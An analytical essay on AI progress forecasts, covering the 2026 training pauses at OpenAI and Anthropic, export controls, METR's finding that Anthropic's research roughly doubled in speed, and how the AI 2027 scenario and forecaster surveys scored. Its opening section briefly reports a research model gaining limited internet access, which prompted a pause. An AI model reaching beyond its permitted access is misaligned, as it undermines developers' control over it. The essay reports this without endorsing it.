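### What the pauses of 2026 delayed

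Governments or developers can also slow AI deliberately, and in 2026 two developers briefly did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Even if all research at OpenAI had stopped, the pause would have delayed the company by at most about 11 days, and probably less, because its suppliers kept building chips.

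Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei wanted better security and alignment first, and said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

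When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The model dates milestones by effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they now prefer to set the level of effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers.

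In a forecasting model like this, postponing one training run by six weeks does little harm as long as research continues. Researchers keep improving their algorithms with the models they already have, and the postponed run can use those improvements. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them during the delay. If it would have made research faster by a fraction s, a simple calculation shows that the lab needs 42 · s/(1 + s) days to catch up.

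| Speed-up from the new model | Delay after six weeks without it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days |
| 10% | 4 days |
| 20% | 7 days |
| 50% | 14 days |

A delay of two to three days therefore corresponds to a speed-up of 5% to 8%, which seems low. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed within a year, according to METR. If four successive models had contributed equally to that doubling, each would have added about 19%, and the delay would be nearly a week. Pretraining may also matter more than it used to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the graph shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

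The calculation also assumes that better algorithms can substitute for the missing model. If some dangerous capability requires the larger model, Anthropic could reach it up to six weeks late. Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to make up part of the lost time but by no means all of it, whereas the AI Futures Project's estimate implies that it makes up about 94%. The two estimates may refer to different delays, since Anthropic's next model could be a month late while the capabilities that worry forecasters arrive almost on time. A delay of a week or two seems more plausible than two days, but either is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. If a rival reaches these capabilities first, Anthropic's delay might not change when the world gets them.

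A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The later milestone is delayed more because more generations of models come before it, and each one starts late.

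*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with an AI system slightly behind the newest one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two. The two analyses agree, but both rely on the same forecasting model and would share any mistake in it.

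Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a projection that depends on a voluntary pause needs a way to verify it, such as inspectors inside the company.

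### Export controls

Pauses of a few weeks barely change compute growth, but export controls can restrict it for years. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

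Applied to the larger gap, the compute-slowdown model gives a rough upper estimate of the controls' effect. In that model, a developer whose compute trails the leader's by 13.5 months is equally far behind in algorithms and horizons. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the follower has about a sixth as much. If the controls caused that whole shortfall over four years, they would have cut Chinese compute growth from fivefold to about 3.2-fold a year. The true effect is probably smaller, since Chinese developers were already behind in 2022 and the gap has other causes, including money and expertise.

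ChinaTalk expects that if American developers held back new models for an extra six months, the American lead would hold or even widen, because Chinese developers would have less to copy and might slow down too. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. A forecaster who assumes that one country's developers slow down while the rest stay on trend will therefore overestimate how quickly the rest catch up.

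### Faster research at Anthropic

The best-documented case of something speeding up the trend comes from Anthropic. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

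The clearest public evidence for the doubling is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adding the newest unreleased models raised that estimate from around 1.7 to 1.9, as thezvi notes. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact.

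METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. This is hard to reconcile with the compute-slowdown model, in which progress can speed up for long only if compute does. The model's equations could still hold if experimental compute grew faster than training compute, but the simpler explanation is that AI systems have become a significant research input that the model leaves out.

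The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is compatible with only a doubling in the speed of progress if AI speeds up slightly more than half of the research process twelvefold and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The unchanged part would then limit the total speed-up to about 2.2-fold, however productive the staff become. If the staff exaggerate and the true gain is threefold, AI must already be helping with three quarters of the process for progress to double, and the limit is fourfold.

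METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

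That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves outsiders with much better evidence about the past year than about the next one. They can see from the index that progress has probably accelerated, but they have to take METR's word that nothing is about to stop it. METR does at least disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

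### Limits on parallel research

If AI can do more of the research, developers might run millions of AI researchers at once, and these might find better algorithms that let even more of them run on the same chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that forecasts of such explosive progress have left out a parameter. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But two teams that write the same paper produce only one idea, so more researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

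Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and assumes that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology to apply it in parallel.

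AI research has technical and organisational limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. AI systems doing research also have to avoid repeating one another's work. They can share code and results instantly, which should bring a large one-time gain over human teams, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

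The forecast depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard forecast of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than their number grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but takes longer. If it improves no faster than technology in general, automation might raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

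The argument is compatible with METR's finding, because research speed could double long before coordination becomes the main obstacle, and METR looked only 12 months ahead. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was mostly assisting people, so the company has hardly tested what huge numbers of independent AI researchers could do. Trammell doesn't say when the limit would start to matter and accepts that it might never delay an explosion. AI researchers could also speed up progress by becoming more intelligent, even if their number didn't grow.

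Trammell proposes an experiment that could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes. Forecasters need that rate to judge whether Anthropic's doubling is the start of a runaway acceleration or a one-time increase.

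## The AI 2027 scenario measured against events

The best-known forecast of a runaway acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to do AI research and by the end of 2027 has AI that beats humans at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, wrote it with three colleagues. They included many dates and numbers so that people could check it later.

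### Where the trend lines stop

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, it also assumes that AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to outpace those trends. It describes this part of the forecast as much less grounded, and says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

The assumption enters through a research multiplier, which is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain gets through a week and a half of research in a week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027. By then OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, only faster and more cheaply. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario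 and compute for the rest. If compute keeps growing as before, a multiplier of m therefore gives

overall pace = 0.5 + 0.5·m

so a multiplier of 4 makes AI progress 2.5 times as fast.

These multipliers are the authors' judgements. For the months after March 2027, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* also relies on judgement to estimate how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortens that time according to the multiplier.

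The date of the superhuman coder looks more like an extrapolation. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses one method that extends METR's time horizons and another that starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench and adds time for the skills that benchmark doesn't test. But the trend alone doesn't produce a superhuman coder by March 2027. METR's doubling time had recently fallen from seven months to four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so its 80% horizon was probably 10 to 15 minutes. Doubling every four months for two years would have raised that to between 11 and 16 hours. In the scenario, AI can by then do tasks that take people years. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

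Forecasters at FutureSearch, who worked on the same model, chose different inputs and got a median of January 2032. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* also gives their median as November 2033 once they allowed for factors outside the model.

The main authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later, so the scenario moves faster than they expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and readers could treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

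### Converting events into a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each quantity a "pace of progress" multiplier. It is 1 if reality keeps up with the scenario and 0.5 if reality moves half as fast. For a milestone that reality has reached,

pace = (time the scenario took) / (time reality took)

with both times starting in April 2025. OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so the pace was between a third and a half. The authors' figure was 0.44.

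In the table, the revenue and SWE-bench figures follow from the published numbers by simple arithmetic, and the others are the authors' own.

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | about 1.2 |
| 80% time horizon | typical run of the authors' model | slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
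| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | from 72% to 85% | 74.5% | about 0.2 |
| AI's speed-up of research | authors' estimate | authors' estimate | 0.17 |

The time-horizon score depends on which curve counts as the forecast. AI 2027's original graph had an error, and measured against that curve, progress was only 0.66 times as fast as forecast. Compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. In the scenario, OpenBrain has trained a public model with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025, about twice what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

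The lowest score is partly an artefact of measuring progress from a starting estimate that was too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI 2027 predicted AI's research speed-up would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and its authors now think it rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from 1.2, the speed-up rose by 0.05 of an expected 0.3, or 17%. The actual rise was 0.25, or 83% of the expected one. After the newsletter Second Thoughts cited the 17% figure, Kokotajlo told its author that something like this had happened: the slope was about right, but the whole line was too high. When the scenario was written, METR hadn't yet published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down.

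To get a single number, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category and then across categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gives higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. They reasonably preferred the lower figure because they are mainly unsure what a given amount of compute will achieve, so the seven successes on compute shouldn't be treated as seven separate successes.

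The choice matters because the authors also use the pace to forecast. A milestone that the scenario reaches in year s should arrive in year

2025.25 + (s − 2025.25) / pace

In the scenario, coding is fully automated at about the start of 2027. Progress at 58% of the scenario's pace would move that date to April 2028, while progress at 84% would move it only to May 2027. By the same formula, the 2030 median for the superhuman coder given by Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, implied a pace of about 40%. Actual progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland expected.

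In July 2026 the authors raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the change is real, because revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario by spring and valuations had caught up with the roughly $1 trillion it gave for April. But the group had also dropped its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the bad miss on SWE-bench. It also dropped some compute predictions that had mostly done well, so the net effect is hard to judge. Research speed-up still lagged far behind the scenario. The worst miss was public concern about AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen. China also hadn't merged its AI companies into a national project, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026.

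### Dates that moved out and back

At first the expected dates moved later. In July 2025 the authors noted that corrections had pushed their model's median for the superhuman coder back by 1.5 years. In December they replaced that model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described a move from 2027 to the early 2030s, which exaggerates the change because it compares the scenario's most likely year with a later median. Kokotajlo called the new timelines "a bit longer still".

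In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. The table gives median dates for the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. This is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | new model with slower early research gains |
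| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | new methods and parameters |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to METR's new task set and to strong results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at a constant four-month doubling time it accounts for about six months of the roughly 18-month shift.

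In August the group added forecasts from revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is u now and an automated coder corresponds to u*, and if u − 1 doubles every T months, the wait is

T · log₂( (u* − 1) / (u − 1) )

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, u* = 20 and T = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The full model gives somewhat earlier dates because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding. The simple formula shows that the estimate of u is the weak point.

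| Present uplift | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the parameters for all three. The group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

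The sharpest change in the forecasts came on 10 November, five days after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration to conclude that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now think 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. He and his colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

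Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The lead appears smaller when calculated from the scenario's published multipliers. In the scenario, AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms twice as fast in late 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. By the formula above, overall progress is then 1.5 times as fast in late 2026 and twice as fast in January. The scenario would therefore pass 1.7 around the turn of the year, only a month or two after METR's measurement. By either calculation, the quantity that was furthest behind the scenario in February was ahead of it by November.

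### Good updating or an unstable method

The AI Futures Project explains each revision to its forecasts in enough detail for others to dispute it. But the direction of the next revision should not be predictable, because a forecaster who could predict it should already have made the change. The group moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. If each direction were equally likely, three moves the same way would happen a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the group reacts too slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that it does, because what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress should have prompted much of the update months earlier. thezvi also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

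The size of the last change is more worrying. In August, Lifland and colleagues published 80% intervals for the automated coder, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Within three months, Lifland's median for a harder milestone had moved to 2027, near the early end of that range. When an interval is that wide, news should rarely move the median so far. Even Kokotajlo's more aggressive version of the model gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November a probability below 4%.

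The group updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. But the method relies on the model being right about futures that were very unlikely under it, just after events had shown that some part of the model was probably wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Those are easier to believe, although several of them also depend on Anthropic's data or on its staff's estimates of their own productivity.

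The two largest changes in the forecast dates both came from new estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. In December 2025 the dates moved later, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate, and in November 2026 they moved earlier because METR's estimate was much higher. The authors responded sensibly both times, but the speedup is badly measured, and under their method small changes in it shift the date by years. The choice of model adds to the spread. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and projected near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

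### Grading one's own scenario

The authors choose which predictions to grade, how to combine the grades, and what value to give a quantity that nobody can observe directly. They don't seem to have used this freedom to make their forecasts look better. They published a grade for each prediction, preferred the lower average in February, and kept the 17% score even though they thought it was harsh. Still, an outside grader with rules fixed in advance would have been better, especially when the group dropped old predictions in the summer.

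The 15 predictions are also correlated, so the 65% and 75% figures reflect one or two underlying trends rather than 15 independent results. A boom in AI investment raises compute, revenue and valuations together, and better models improve both benchmark scores and time horizons. If every pair of predictions had a correlation of 0.5, the average of 15 would be about as informative as the average of two independent ones.

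Those trends also belong to the easier part of the scenario. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, an ordinary continuation of progress until early 2027 and then a massive leap, and that getting the first right doesn't imply the second. This is correct, and it also weakens the case for using an average pace to date events in 2027. Even if revenue and compute grow at 75% of the scenario's pace, that doesn't show whether AI can take over research. Lifland replied to a similar argument in the newsletter that evidence for or against the leap should appear before it happens, though it will need careful interpretation. METR's report is such evidence, but Anthropic withheld so much of the data that one sceptic, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam's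 figures on the length of real tasks inside OpenAI are evidence against the leap.

The forecast for 2027 will be easier to grade than the leap because it names a milestone and a year. But since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of the authors assumed this, but the supporting documents implied the opposite. The forecasts are now conditional on that pace, so a long pause in development would excuse a miss. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by January 2028, graders will have to decide whether delays like Anthropic's six-week one count as a substantial slowdown.

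## How forecasters' predictions for 2025 and 2026 scored

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues worked out how to grade AI 2027 after publishing it. Several larger groups have forecast AI progress under rules that the organisers set beforehand, and enough deadlines have passed to check the results. Most of these forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Their forecasts overestimated some of its effects on the world and underestimated others.

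### What a score measures

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution rule, which states what counts as the outcome, who measures it and when. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. At the deadline, Wilkins, in *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, called this "not even close", but admitted that it's hard to tell who or what writes most code. Amodei's forecast, as Wilkins quotes it, also doesn't specify whose code to count, and AI's share could be very different for Anthropic's own programmers than for the whole software industry.

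The score for a numerical forecast is the size and direction of its error. Errors in both directions may just be noise, but if nearly all of them go the same way, the forecaster probably assumed the wrong growth rate.

For a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives one event an 80% chance and another a 30% chance, and both happen. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.49, so the Brier score is the average of the two, 0.265. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster did slightly worse than someone who answers 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

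Over many questions, about 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome. Overconfidence is sometimes visible before the outcome is known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini asked readers for 90% intervals on how well AI would rank in a programming contest. Their intervals were so narrow, and disagreed so much, that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

All of these scores need to be compared with a baseline, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". Forecasting 62% for a benchmark that ends the year at 82% is a large error, but if the benchmark started the year at 35%, forecasting no change would have been much worse.

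### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its newsletter readers and followers on X to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Of these, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. The group was therefore unusually bullish on AI, and its results are weak evidence of what typical researchers expected. Cotra, whose forecast for 2026 soon proved too low, came third.

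The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, tasks from cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
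| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was more accurate than assuming no change, and on two it was nearly exact. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's reported score of 24% was higher than the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI found that the median forecast from before the announcement was roughly 30 percentage points too low, and the median from after it was about 10 points too high. The median of all the forecasts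 together was 40%.

Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. Among the few dozen who explained their answers, some said the benchmark looked hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected an S-curve in which scores would rise steeply until the benchmark saturated near 90%. Mistakes in the benchmark don't seem to explain the shortfall, because 87% of its problems have been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI has run on it.

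A resolution rule can go wrong even when it names a benchmark, as happened with OSWorld. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI also raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecast error.

On average across the seven questions, 77% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the actual outcome. This is encouraging, but all the intervals for a question are scored against the same outcome, so the 906 intervals are more like seven tests.

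### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened, so the squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average to a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

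Many forecasters had doubted that AI would soon meaningfully help people with only basic training with such weapons. But the answers to these questions also depended on whether OpenAI was willing to raise its own ratings, so the forecasts reflect expectations about the company as well as its models.

The revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by almost half. This may be partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. If forecasters took $4.7 billion as the year-end figure, they were predicting 3.4-fold growth in 2025. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. If they noticed the date, they were predicting growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and a newer starting figure wouldn't have helped. Either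 way, most of the error came from underestimating growth, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Some people may also have confused annualised revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, with total revenue for 2025. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised figure and only two clearly used the total.

Forecasts of public concern, by contrast, were too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a national issue within the year, but the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem barely moved. A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

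### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs larger and more formal studies, which include superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

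Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

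If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the score for answering 50% each time. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness seems to have been specific to AI. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain it, since both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they actually captured.

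Two earlier contests gave similar results. Sarma and colleagues describe one that machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress.

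Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with 339 experts alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Late that year, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. The score is therefore noisy, but the forecast was still far too low.

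In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The longest measured by then was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

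The panel's forecast of an increase from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in the 255 days then left in the year implies a doubling time of about 210 days, almost exactly METR's older estimate for 2019 to 2025. METR's newer estimate, for models since 2023, was 131 days, which would have given nearly six hours. On a longer-range question, the median expert predicted even slower progress, with the 80% horizon not reaching eight hours until 2030. Even with a 210-day doubling time, AI would get there in 2027.

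Some of the panel's long-range questions have no measurable outcome, so the institute plans to settle them by asking panel members later. It will count artificial general intelligence as existing once more than half of them agree that it does. Such questions are easy to misread, and the institute had to correct its first report after readers found an error in how it had presented one of them, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

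### Todd's comparison of 18 months

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares many people's forecasts with events. It concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were generally the only ones who were too optimistic. Its author, the writer Benjamin Todd, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He was also a member of the institute's panel and had made some formal forecasts himself.

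| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists), 6 hours (Todd) | passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
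| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro score is higher than the institute's 33%, presumably because the problems keep changing, but both are well above the forecasts.

Todd gives two reasons for predicting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged low benchmark scores, which can look stuck near zero while models are improving quickly. On the log-odds scale that Epoch AI uses for its benchmark curves, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, compared with 0.81 for going from 10% to 20% and only 0.2 for going from 10% to 12%.

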